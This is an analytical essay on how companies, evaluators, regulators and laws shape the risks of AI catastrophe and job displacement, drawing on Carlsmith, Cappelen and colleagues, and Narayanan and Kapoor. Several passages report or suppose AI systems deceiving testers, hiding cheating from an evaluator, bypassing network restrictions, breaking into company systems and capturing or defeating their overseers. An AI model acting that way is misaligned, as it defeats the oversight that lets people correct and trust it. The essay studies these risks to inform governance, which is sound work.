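# How Institutions Around AI Systems Affect the Risks of Catastrophe and Job Displacement

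## What institutional control structures are, and the two risks they bear on

An institutional control structure consists of the organisations, oversight bodies and legal constraints that can direct, limit or stop what an artificial intelligence (AI) system does, and the information those organisations and bodies receive. For a commercial AI model, it includes the company that trains the model, the outside experts who test it, the regulators and courts with authority over the company, and the hospitals, banks and other firms that use it. These structures affect two widely discussed risks. Some researchers fear that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe, such as mass death or a permanent loss of human control. Some, often the same people, expect AI to take over much of the paid work people now do. Either outcome depends partly on what AI systems can do and partly on what companies, inspectors,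 employers and governments let them do. Predictions differ greatly in how they account for these people and institutions.

### Organisations, oversight bodies and legal constraints

A company's own staff make the first decisions about a model. Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of risk thresholds that the company wrote for itself, required Anthropic to judge whether the model was dangerous enough to need stronger precautions. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), described the process: staff collect test results, the numbers are somewhat higher than last time, and Anthropic decides whether they cross a threshold. Mowshowitz accepted the decision on biological weapons but disputed the one on AI research, citing an outside estimate that AI was speeding up such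 research inside Anthropic about 1.9-fold. That estimate concerned a different internal model, so it does not settle the dispute.

An oversight body is a board, evaluator, auditor, regulator or court that can inspect or overrule those who build or use an AI system. One example is METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (Reuters, October 2026) reports that six METR employees now have office space at Anthropic, company hardware, and roughly the access that its own risk assessment teams have. They cannot access customer data or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, though it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Because Anthropic chooses its evaluators, experts quoted by Reuters doubt their independence. METR can inspect Anthropic's work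 but cannot overrule the company. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes this lack of power as the main gap in present arrangements, in which outside evaluators can inspect and warn but cannot stop anything.

Legal constraints include statutes, licences, contracts, court rulings and government orders. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get permission before it let any foreign national, anywhere in the world, use two earlier models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company believed that officials were reacting to a method of getting round Fable's safeguards, and it considered the weaknesses found with that method minor. It still switched both models off for all customers. Officials lifted the order on 30 June, after the company promised to address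 security risks and to work with the government on standards for later models, as Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. The order was a binding constraint, meaning a rule that changes what an actor does. Many rules are not binding in this sense, because they require what the company would have done anyway.

Nobody designed these layers as a whole. *Signals in the Noise* (Stix et al., 2026) describes oversight of advanced AI as a scattered set of partly overlapping instruments, with no single end-to-end control system.

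### What the term leaves out

Technical safeguards, such as the classifiers in Fable 5.2, are separate from institutional control structures. These programs screen users' requests and block high-risk ones about hacking or biology, which another Claude model then answers. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the new version blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing than the previous one, and that Anthropic considers the protection equally strong. The institution decides how much the classifiers should block and which customers may use Mythos 5.2, the same model with looser settings.

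Rosenbacke and colleagues make the same distinction. Technical control concerns whether anyone can monitor, constrain or stop a system, while institutional control concerns whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to do so. Neither works without the other, because an engineer may have an off switch but no permission to use it, and a regulator may order the shutdown of a system that has no working switch.

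The term "institutional control structure" is also narrower than "institution" in the social sciences, which covers any lasting rule or norm that shapes behaviour, including custom and marriage. Such norms affect how people adopt AI; widespread distrust of machine-written letters, for example, would slow their use. But no one can halt a particular system by invoking general distrust, and an institutional control structure must include someone who could at least try to halt one.

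### Two risks, decided in different places

Catastrophic risk is the chance of very large harm, such as mass death or permanent loss of human control, but definitions differ on how large the harm must be. California's Senate Bill 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets a fairly low threshold. Its definition covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys more than $1 billion of property, after an AI model has helped to make a weapon of mass destruction, committed a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or escaped its developer's control. Other writers reserve the word "catastrophe" for the death of most of humanity, so an estimate of its probability means little unless its author states the threshold.

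The debate about how AI could cause a catastrophe focuses mostly on loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems whose actions matter. Loss of control can be temporary, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that neither a temporary loss of control nor severe harm shows that the damage is permanent.

Labour displacement is the loss of tasks, jobs or wage income because AI does work that people did. These losses can occur separately. A translator may lose half of her tasks and keep her job, or keep all her tasks at a lower rate of pay. Reinstatement, the creation of new tasks that employ people, can offset displacement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that AI could perform or assist with tasks in around 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones. The report's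 employment data, from before December 2025, showed much less change. Studies of the United States and Denmark found no effect on total employment, while several others found falling employment among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI.

Different people make the decisions that most affect each of the two risks. Only a handful of companies, called frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose models. Senate Bill 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places its heaviest duties on those with over $500 million in yearly revenue. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as examples of the firms the bill covers. A few dozen executives can decide to train a more dangerous model or to hold one back. They can also agree on pacing, or slowing the growth of AI capabilities to gain time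 for safety work, though no company can slow the others by itself.

Job displacement depends on many thousands of employers, each deciding whether to buy an AI system, what to use it for and whom to keep. Economists call the spread of a technology into ordinary use diffusion, and AI's diffusion has been very uneven. In one set of US figures that Bengio and colleagues report, AI use ranged from 18% in the information sector to 1.4% in construction and agriculture, although all of these sectors could buy much the same models. The nature of the work explains part of the gap. Another part probably comes from bottlenecks, which are steps such as approval, testing or reorganisation that limit how fast a new capability changes the world.

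This division has exceptions. A power company that lets an AI system operate its grid affects the risk of catastrophe, and Bengio and colleagues list the access and permissions that users grant among the factors that determine how severe a loss of control could be. A developer that halves its prices affects jobs everywhere. Both risks involve an externality, a cost that an actor ignores because it falls on others. The developer does not pay for most of the harm from a disaster, and the employer does not pay for a dismissed worker's lost years. But a law that corrects the developer's incentives needs to reach only a few firms, while one that corrects the employer's must reach nearly the whole economy.

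### Four ways a prediction can treat institutions

Some predictions omit institutions. A forecaster who took the 60% estimate to mean that 60% of jobs will disappear would make this mistake, because the estimate covers what AI could technically affect and doesn't account for employers, unions or licensing boards. Arguments about catastrophe can have the same gap when they go directly from a model's abilities to its victory over humanity. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats a model's behaviour as often insufficient for assessing risk, and includes institutions and incentives in the system that a risk assessor should study. The assessor still has to work out how the model, institutions and incentives affect one another.

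Other predictions treat institutions as fixed. For example, an economist might expect AI to repeat the history of earlier automation, with hardship for displaced workers followed by higher real wages, and assume that schools, courts and wage bargaining will keep working as they did. Forecasters make a related assumption when they ask about "business as usual", a scenario in which no one adopts any further AI-specific mitigation.

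A third approach represents institutions with a number, most often the speed of AI adoption. A simple model might assume that firms hand over a tenth of the remaining suitable tasks to AI each year. This is useful because readers can change the number and see how much the forecast depends on it, but the rate doesn't change in response to unemployment, elections or the accident record.

The most demanding approach models institutions as actors that respond to events and to each other. A regulator might suspend releases after an accident, and developers who foresee this might test more carefully beforehand or keep their strongest models for internal use. Feedback loops, borrowed from engineering, are one way to represent these responses. The events of June 2026 suggest why the extra work can be worthwhile. A forecaster who had represented US regulation as a fixed delay before each release would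 have missed an order that arrived after the release, a company that cut off every customer to comply, and a rival, OpenAI, that then limited the launch of its new model at the government's request. This approach requires more assumptions, since the modeler must specify how a regulator or a company will behave in circumstances that neither has yet faced.

### The counterfactual test

We can test whether an institutional structure affects a predicted outcome by comparing the outcome with and without the structure while holding AI capabilities fixed. If R(c, S) is the predicted outcome when AI has capabilities c and structure S operates, the effect of the structure is R(c, S) − R(c, no S). Holding c fixed avoids the common mistake of crediting the structure with the effects of a change in AI. For example, if a hospital introduces a safety rule and a better AI system in the same year, its error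 rate may fall because of the AI system alone. Pacing is meant to change capabilities, so the test for it compares two scenarios that start with the same capabilities but may differ in capabilities later.

A hypothetical hospital uses an AI system that diagnoses 1,000 scans a week and gets 50 of them wrong. The hospital could treat patients based on the diagnoses alone, or it could require a doctor to sign each diagnosis first.

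The effect on patients depends on the doctor. One who catches 30 of the 50 errors but overturns 10 correct diagnoses reduces the number of wrong results to 30. A hurried doctor who catches five and overturns none leaves 45. One who catches 10 but overturns 20 correct diagnoses raises the number to 60, so the rule harms patients. There is some reason to worry about the hurried doctor. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants corrected an AI system's mistakes less often when doing so took extra effort. The task was data labelling, which is very different from medicine, but they also cite a clinical study in which doctors became about 6% worse at finding tumours unaided after three months of working with AI. Requiring a doctor's signature also controls only one diagnosis at a time. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which examines the oversight of AI-supported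 head scans, adds audits, safety boards and regulators who can require a hospital to withdraw a system.

The rule's effect on doctors' jobs is simpler to calculate. Suppose that five full-time doctors used to read the 1,000 scans, and that checking and signing the machine's diagnoses takes a fifth as long. The hospital then needs one doctor for this work with the rule and none without it, so the rule saves one of the five jobs. If cheap diagnosis led the hospital to scan five times as many patients, the rule would keep all five doctors busy, but they would be checking a machine's work. If the hospital's insurer would have insisted on a signature anyway, the rule has no effect on patients or jobs.

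The hospital's rule has no effect on a more capable model that its developer has built but not yet released, because there is no diagnosis to sign. Such a model can still be dangerous. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests bypassed network restrictions, tried to hide that they had cheated an evaluator, and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and another company, Hugging Face. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. Only a structure that applies inside the developer could have shortened that delay. Senate Bill 53 does cover internal use, but mainly by requiring information. Large developers must send the state a summary of their risk assessments, by default every three months, and must report a critical safety incident within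 15 days of discovering it.

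## Where institutions enter the arguments for AI catastrophe

The best-known argument that AI will cause a catastrophe starts from the kind of system people are likely to build and concludes that such systems will control the future. Institutions barely appear in it, but several of its steps are predictions about what companies and governments will allow. Those predictions could be wrong even if its claims about the technology are right.

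### The standard argument

AI Impacts, a research group that collects arguments about AI risk, gives a short version of the argument for catastrophe in four steps. An institution could interrupt each step.

1. People will build AI agents, which are systems that pursue goals on their own. A government could forbid the most capable ones, or the few companies able to train them could hold back.
2. People won't find out how to give these agents goals that are compatible with human welfare. No regulator can solve a scientific problem by decree, but one could block the release of a system whose goals nobody can check.
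3. Developers will make the agents highly competent, so the agents will gain the power to achieve their goals. An agent still needs computers, money and permissions, and data centres, banks and employers can refuse them.
4. AI systems will therefore control most of the future and direct it against human interests. This assumes that people cannot take back the power they have lost.

One objection on the AI Impacts list is that the argument for AI catastrophe seems to apply to corporations too. A large company is more capable than any individual, and its goals differ from human welfare, yet companies have not taken over the world, partly because courts, tax authorities and competitors constrain them. A commenter on the list doubted that these constraints would work as well on AI. Multinational companies already hire teams of accountants to find gaps in tax law, and an organisation with cheap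 machine intelligence could search for gaps in every rule that applied to it.

### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the opposite end and ask how humanity could avoid destruction. Their version of the argument has only two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, which could happen in four main ways:

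- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

"Destruction" has a high threshold, covering extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts thousands of years, and a world in which people can no longer make meaningful choices about their lives. AI systems merely holding political power would not count. The period is also long, at a few thousand years.

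The ban is a purely institutional route to survival. Oversight is partly institutional, because it needs people with the authority to act on the results as well as technical tools such as lie detectors for AI models. Institutions affect the other two routes less directly, for example by paying for alignment research.

A ban requires decision-makers to believe that AI is extremely dangerous, judge that the danger outweighs the benefits, and coordinate with rivals. Belief alone is not enough. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have mentioned probabilities of disaster of about 10–25% in interviews, yet all three continue to develop AI. Most of the risk each company creates falls on others, and if one company stopped, the others would not have to.

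Cappelen and colleagues think that accidents might overcome these obstacles. The accident would have to be large, clearly the fault of an AI system, and without an easy fix that would let developers carry on. The precedents are mixed. Nuclear accidents greatly slowed the building of reactors, but cars kill more than a million people a year and no country has banned them. Enforcement may be easier for AI than for many other technologies, because training large models takes special chips that are scarce and very hard to make.

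The case against oversight is that every method has a weak point, such as a human reviewer who misses something or a shutdown switch that fails, and small risks accumulate. If oversight had a 0.1% chance of fatal failure each year, the total risk would be about 5% over 50 years and 63% over 1,000 years. The pessimism therefore depends heavily on the time frame. An arrangement that worked for 50 years and then failed would be a failure by this argument's standard, even though it would have protected everyone now alive for decades and given researchers that time to work on alignment.

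Cappelen and colleagues have two further objections, which also apply over shorter periods. First, danger and safety will not grow at the same rate, so even under a good system of oversight, there will be years when a new ability appears before anyone knows how to contain it. Second, developers who have made a system safe tend to use the safety margin to build a more powerful one.

### Multiplying the failures

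In this framework, humanity is destroyed only if all four routes fail. Let *t*, *b*, *a* and *o* be the chances that the technical plateau, the ban, alignment and oversight succeed, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed. The probability of catastrophe is then

P = (1 − *t*)(1 − *b*)(1 − *a*)(1 − *o*).

Cappelen and colleagues describe an "alignment fan" who gives the four routes chances of 10%, 20%, 50% and 40%. The chance that all four fail is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 21.6%. The table keeps the technical plateau at 10% and alignment at 50%, and changes only the two institutional numbers. The rows below the first are hypothetical.

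| Institutions | Ban succeeds | Oversight succeeds | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment fan's estimate | 20% | 40% | 21.6% |
| No protection | 0% | 0% | 45.0% |
| Weak | 5% | 10% | 38.5% |
| Strong | 40% | 70% | 8.1% |

On the alignment fan's numbers, institutions therefore cut the risk by more than half. The reduction in percentage points depends on the other two numbers. For someone who thinks alignment is 90% likely to succeed, the risk would be 9% without institutions and 4.3% with the same ban and oversight.

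Readers can easily misuse the formula by treating the routes as independent, when the conditions that make one institution fail may well make the next one fail too. Suppose the world is equally likely to be cooperative or competitive. In a cooperative world, a ban has a 35% chance of success and oversight has a 70% chance; in a competitive world, the chances are 5% and 10%. The averages are still 20% and 40%. But if the ban has failed, the world is probably competitive, so the chance that oversight succeeds is only 34%. This raises the risk of catastrophe from 21.6% to 23.6%.

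Raising one of the two institutional numbers can also lower the other. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety technology that stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody bans further development, and ten years later a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. In the alignment fan's calculation, raising the chance of successful oversight from 40% to 50% would not reduce the overall risk if it also lowered the chance of a ban from 20% to 4%. This result is awkward for safety work, but it depends on accidents leading to bans, and there is little evidence that they do.

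No one has measured any of these inputs. The risk is 0.01% if every route has a 90% chance of success and about 66% if every route has a 10% chance. Cappelen and colleagues conclude only that putting the risk below 5% requires a lot of confidence. To get the risk down to 5%, someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance must still believe that alignment or oversight would succeed at least 75% of the time if powerful AI arrived.

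### Incentives and correction in Carlsmith's argument

Carlsmith's earlier and influential *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) instead divides the path to disaster into six premises. It considers AI systems that make plans, understand how gaining power would help them, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. Carlsmith estimated the probability that each premise would hold by 2070, assuming the previous ones were true.

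| Premise | Probability | What it assumes about institutions |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | Very little |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Customers and governments reward useful systems |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than ones that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Testing, regulation and liability don't make the risky ones unattractive |
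| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Companies and governments respond badly to earlier warnings |
| The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | Attempts at correction fail |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Nothing |

The product is about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10%, but he didn't publish new figures for the separate premises, so it's unclear whether he had changed his mind about AI or about institutions. A reader who considers the first premise settled can set it to 100%, which raises the original product to about 8%.

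In the third premise, Carlsmith predicts that people will release AI systems that will seek power, because these systems will be useful and will behave well in tests. He acknowledges that companies have strong reasons to avoid disasters. People would stop flying if engineers could not stop aircraft from crashing, and the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX led to about $20 billion in direct costs. But he thinks the pressure to use a dangerous system could still be strong, and compares such systems to genetically engineered chimpanzees that are cleverer than people and can design vaccines. In a pandemic, the pressure to use the chimpanzees would be enormous, even if everyone knew that they might seize power given the chance.

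As more companies and countries become able to build such systems, at least one of them is more likely to be careless. Competition can make this worse by penalising whoever spends longest on safety. But Carlsmith concedes that this doesn't settle the matter. Drug companies also compete to be first, and regulation and legal liability have kept their safety standards from collapsing. Whether the same will be true of AI is an empirical question about institutions, and what looks like an estimate of technical difficulty depends partly on the answer.

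The fourth and fifth premises depend on whether people correct AI systems that misbehave. Carlsmith expects weaker systems to misbehave first and calls these episodes warning shots. Regulators might respond with recalls, new laws or treaties, and he points out that nuclear weapons have spread less than he would have predicted in 1950. He still doubts that warnings will be enough. Developers may fix only the symptom, for instance by training a model not to tell lies that the developers can detect. More capable systems will get caught less often, which could look like progress. And some people will go ahead despite the warnings, much as governments have known about climate change for decades without solving it.

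If the fourth and fifth premises each had a probability of 90%, because nobody heeded warnings or corrected problems, the original 5% estimate would rise to 16%. If each had a probability of 20%, it would fall to 0.8%. Institutions don't account for the whole difference, because the two premises also cover technical matters, such as how far ahead the systems plan. Still, the range shows how much the estimate depends on the response to trouble.

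*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that dividing up the problem this way may bias estimates downwards. The division focuses on whether humanity avoids a particular disaster, when the better question may be whether humanity reaches a state in which disaster is extremely unlikely. Reaching that state demands much more of institutions, because after correcting one dangerous system they still have to deal with the next. Carlsmith also acknowledges that people hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so adding premises tends to lower the overall probability.

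### The checkpoints argument

Some critics think these calculations underestimate how many chances people will have to intervene. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the critics' reasoning as a formal argument. In this argument, a superintelligence (an AI far better than humans in virtually every domain) can threaten humanity only after people build it, give up control of the resources it runs on, automate the whole economy, let it access weapons of mass destruction, and then fail to switch it off. People can intervene at any of these checkpoints, so they are able to prevent the catastrophe.

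The first checkpoint is the decision to build a system, and the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that if a doomsday computer would be dangerous, people shouldn't build one. Blake Richards and his co-authors argue that a superintelligence would depend on people for energy and chips, so it would want to preserve humanity until machines could run the entire economy. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, asked whether people wouldn't notice the danger and turn the computers off, but by 2023 he was warning of existential risk, mostly from malicious use.

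Swoboda and colleagues reply that relying on the later checkpoints underestimates a superintelligence. It could make money on financial markets, break into weapons systems, and store copies of itself in many places. It could also become so entangled with power grids and banks that shutting it down would cause a disaster. They find the first checkpoint more promising, but it works only if people recognise that they are about to build something dangerous and cooperate to prevent it. New abilities have often surprised developers, and no leading AI company joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, called for in 2023.

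The reply is convincing about recognition and cooperation. The argument's conclusion is also weaker than it seems, because a catastrophe that can be prevented may still happen. If each of five checkpoints independently had a 50% chance of stopping a dangerous system, about 3% of such systems would pass all five. If the same commercial or military pressure decided the result at every checkpoint, as many as 50% could pass.

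Events in 2026 support both sides. In June, Anthropic shut down two models after the US government ordered it to, which shows that a checkpoint after release can work when the developer complies. In May, OpenAI's engineers saw unauthorised traffic from the company's AI agents but didn't recognise it as a chance to intervene.

### "Institutions will adapt"

A broader objection is that institutions learn. Aviation, nuclear energy, medicine and finance all developed safety standards and regulators, and AI could do the same. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* accepts this as a substantial reason for caution about predictions of catastrophe. But it argues that these cases show only that institutions can improve, not that they will improve enough, or soon enough, for a particular AI system.

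The same paper expresses the problem as a gap between two quantities,

G(*t*) = C_AI(*t*) − C_control(*t*),

where C_AI stands for what AI systems can do that has serious consequences, and C_control for the combined ability of developers, governments and technical safeguards to understand, limit and interrupt it. If the first grows faster than the second, the gap widens even while institutions are improving. Keeping pace isn't necessarily enough either, because the safeguards may have been inadequate at the start. A widening gap can also be harmless for a time if there was a large safety margin. Nobody has a common unit for the two quantities, so the formula can organise the disagreement but can't resolve it.

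The comparison with aviation is weakest on learning from accidents. Investigators learned from crashes, and the rest of the world survived each one and could apply the lesson. Swoboda and colleagues note that with a superintelligence humanity probably gets only one attempt. People could learn from smaller AI accidents first, but if Carlsmith is right, visible failures will become rarer as systems get better at avoiding detection. Regulators also have to learn from companies that know more than they do. *Signals in the Noise* describes this information advantage as one reason ordinary regulation may fall behind, and cites research suggesting governments can become complacent after their first safety measures.

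One argument on the AI Impacts list is that events could move so fast that people no longer have time to make real choices. The counterargument is that AI may speed up human decisions too. For example, a regulator might use AI to search a developer's test records in an afternoon. People who regard AI as a normal technology expect slow institutions to hold back its effects, which would give everyone more time to adapt.

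Regulators may have to act before they have much experience to learn from. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds only weak evidence for loss of control in current systems, but argues that this doesn't refute the theory, since the relevant behaviour may appear only at capability levels that no one has tested. It concludes that governance can't rest on probability estimates alone when the harm might be irreversible. This is reasonable, but institutions have rarely prepared for a kind of accident they have never seen.

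### When a system could defeat its overseers

The strongest reason for leaving institutions out of the argument is that a sufficiently capable AI system could defeat them, in which case the details of boards and regulators would hardly matter. It could deceive the evaluators, act faster than regulators can respond, or capture institutions by persuading, paying or threatening the people who run them. But these require very different levels of capability.

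Deception requires the least of an AI system. The system must be able to tell a test from real use, know what the testers want to see, and have some goal that being deployed would serve, but it doesn't have to be better than humans at everything. Carlsmith expects weaker systems to deceive crudely, like children whose lies adults easily spot. The OpenAI agents that tried to hide their cheating from an evaluator in 2026 fit this description. Once deception is possible, good test results are weaker evidence of safety, so an oversight body needs protections that still work if a system has deceived its testers, such as limits on what it can access.

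Whether AI systems outpace institutions depends more on their speed and numbers than on their intelligence. Cappelen and colleagues point out that millions of AI systems of roughly human intelligence could threaten humanity if they controlled much of the economy and many weapons. No inspector could follow all their decisions. But people would first have to give them that control, and institutions can influence whether that happens.

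Capturing or overpowering institutions altogether requires far more. Carlsmith stresses that a system can outperform the best individual humans without outperforming the best human organisations, which have advanced technology and may have trustworthy AI of their own. The example of corporations gives only limited reassurance, because the abilities and values of their people constrain them, and a fully automated organisation would lack that restraint. Still, an AI system seeking power would have to hide its activity from banks, governments and the operators of its computers, and some of what it wanted would be hard to hide, such as a factory for advanced chips, which costs billions of dollars. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly distinguishes intelligence from the resources and authority that turn it into influence.

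The claim that institutions are irrelevant is true only if an AI system could defeat organised humanity with all its tools, and had goals that gave it a reason to. Superintelligence is usually defined as intellectual performance that greatly exceeds that of humans in virtually all domains, and it takes further assumptions to conclude that a superintelligent system would win. Those assumptions may be true. If a system that could defeat humanity existed and had hostile goals, it would be unwise to expect much from a regulator.

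Even then, institutions would have mattered earlier, by influencing whether anyone built the system, how long researchers had to work on its goals, and how much computing power, money and access it started with. In the counterfactual test, the difference between R(*c*, S) and R(*c*, no S) may shrink to almost nothing when capability *c* is extremely high, but structure S can still affect whether and when AI reaches that level. A superintelligence can't oppose a ban that prevents it from being built, but the companies hoping to build it can lobby against the ban, perhaps with help from earlier, weaker AI systems.

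Institutions can also fail long before superintelligence exists. A specialised system with access to critical infrastructure might do great harm under a careless operator. In scenarios of gradual disempowerment, people lose their influence as AI replaces their work, without any system having to defeat them. *The Economics of p(doom)* cites research that finds AI experts polarised between seeing AI as a controllable tool and seeing it as an uncontrollable agent. On the first view, institutions can matter throughout AI's development, while on the second they matter mostly before the agent exists, which makes early decisions about training and access more important.

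## The argument that slow-moving institutions limit both risks

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, have made the best-known case that AI is a controllable tool. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. They expect AI to take decades too, because companies, regulators and workers have to change before an invention can have large effects. Slow institutions protect much better against job losses than against catastrophe, and Narayanan and Kapoor use different arguments for the two risks.

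### From invention to diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor divide a technology's path into stages. Invention produces a new method, such as the large language model, and innovation turns it into products. Adoption happens when a person or company decides to use a product. Diffusion may also require changes to company structures, norms and laws. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan splits the later part into early adoption and adaptation, and lists what limits the speed of each stage.

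| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same popular ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Studies of how much it helps users | Capable models are often unreliable as products |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | People need time to learn, and worry about safety |
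| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Companies must reorganise, and laws and norms must change |

The limits are tightest where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay draws on their earlier review of about 50 uses of machine learning to make predictions about individuals, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most still relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old, partly because complex models fail in ways that are hard to foresee. For example, the health software company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the tests counted cases that doctors had already spotted as successful predictions.

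Slow adoption can also hold back invention. Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop because engineers had to learn from each cautious road trial before attempting a harder one. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after three hours of playing against itself. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* (2025) traces much of the disagreement about timing to this contrast, since slow customers won't delay very advanced AI if developers can build it in a laboratory.

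The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts much faster progress, points out in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. An AI system that learned as efficiently would need far fewer trials. This is a good objection to any fixed limit on learning, but a regulator could still require a long record of safe driving before approving a car that had learned to drive in an afternoon.

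### Who stays in control

Narayanan and Kapoor describe a future in which AI is far more advanced than it was when they wrote, and a growing share of human work consists of controlling it. Organisations would audit AI systems before use, monitor them during use and limit what they can access. They would use a system for important jobs only after it had proved reliable in unimportant ones. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect a person to approve every action, which would either cancel most of the benefit or lead the reviewer to approve actions without properly checking them.

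The AI Futures Project doubts that companies are this careful. In 2025 the social network X released an update to its chatbot, Grok, which then called itself "MechaHitler" and posted graphic abuse for hours. X briefly took Grok down, then restored it, and millions of people kept using it to check facts. The episode is good evidence of poor testing but weaker evidence about control, since Grok wasn't running anything important and X could still switch it off.

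The two sides disagree more about what happens when AI becomes much more capable. The AI Futures Project accepts audits and monitoring for systems of roughly human ability, but says that relying on them against a superintelligence would be like relying on a good password against a national intelligence agency. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) uses the example of chess, where people once hoped to stay useful by working with computers but had nothing left to add by about 2013. Narayanan and Kapoor agree about chess but think few real-world tasks resemble it. If many tasks do resemble chess, people might keep the authority to overrule AI systems but rarely know when to use it.

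### Separate arguments for jobs and misuse

Kapoor and Narayanan separated their arguments most clearly in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They were replying to Derek Thompson, a writer who agreed with them about jobs but worried much more than they did about cyberattacks and biological weapons.

Their argument about jobs is as follows:

1. A new AI ability has little effect on employment until companies build products around it, reorganise their work and satisfy regulators.
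2. These steps take years, and making the AI more capable does little to shorten them.
3. Rapid, widespread job loss is therefore unlikely.

Their argument about misuse has different premises:

1. Attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, so the danger depends on whether a new ability helps attackers more than defenders.
2. Governments can't keep the ability away from attackers for long, because the methods for building AI are well known and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best.
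3. Society can strengthen its defences enough to limit the harm.
4. Governments should therefore invest mainly in resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm, instead of restricting who can build or use powerful AI.

A person can accept either argument without the other. Thompson accepts the first and rejects the second. An economist could do the reverse, expecting companies to replace staff quickly and to use the same AI to repair their security.

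Slow institutions even weaken the argument about misuse. A hospital that takes five years to adopt a diagnostic tool may take just as long to replace its vulnerable software, while a criminal can use a new model on the day it comes out. The delay that protects the hospital's staff from replacement also leaves its patients exposed. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended. They also think the US government has become bad at the work needed to protect them, which includes passing laws, finding money and coordinating many agencies.

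### Resilience or restricted access

The alternative to resilience is nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous AI in few hands. Kapoor and Narayanan compare it to the control of nuclear weapons, which has taken decades of diplomacy and inspection and was feasible partly because bombs need enriched uranium. They see no physical equivalent for AI. Cappelen and colleagues, by contrast, thought scarce chips would make a ban on training easier to enforce. Both could be right, because a shortage of chips may stop most groups from building the most capable model but not from using a slightly weaker one a few months later.

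The main precedent for resilience is computer security. Fuzzers, programs that test software automatically, have for years found flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone can download them. Defenders used them to fix their own systems, which they could access more easily than attackers could. But in the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites. The comparison with AI is also imperfect, because a fuzzer finds flaws but can't plan and carry out a break-in, which OpenAI's agents did in 2026.

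For biological weapons, Kapoor and Narayanan emphasise the steps an attacker must take after getting information from an AI model. The attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials. These measures would also work against attackers who never used AI, so they are worthwhile even if forecasts about AI are wrong.

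Kapoor and Narayanan accept some restrictions but set a higher bar for "extraordinary" interventions, which tend to act before any harm has occurred, burden companies that aren't directly responsible for it, and bypass the normal process of making law. The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic in June 2026 arguably had all three features. Kapoor and Narayanan are more favourable to testing before release, because it can give defenders time to prepare. A few months might be enough to patch a popular web browser, but probably not the systems in every hospital.

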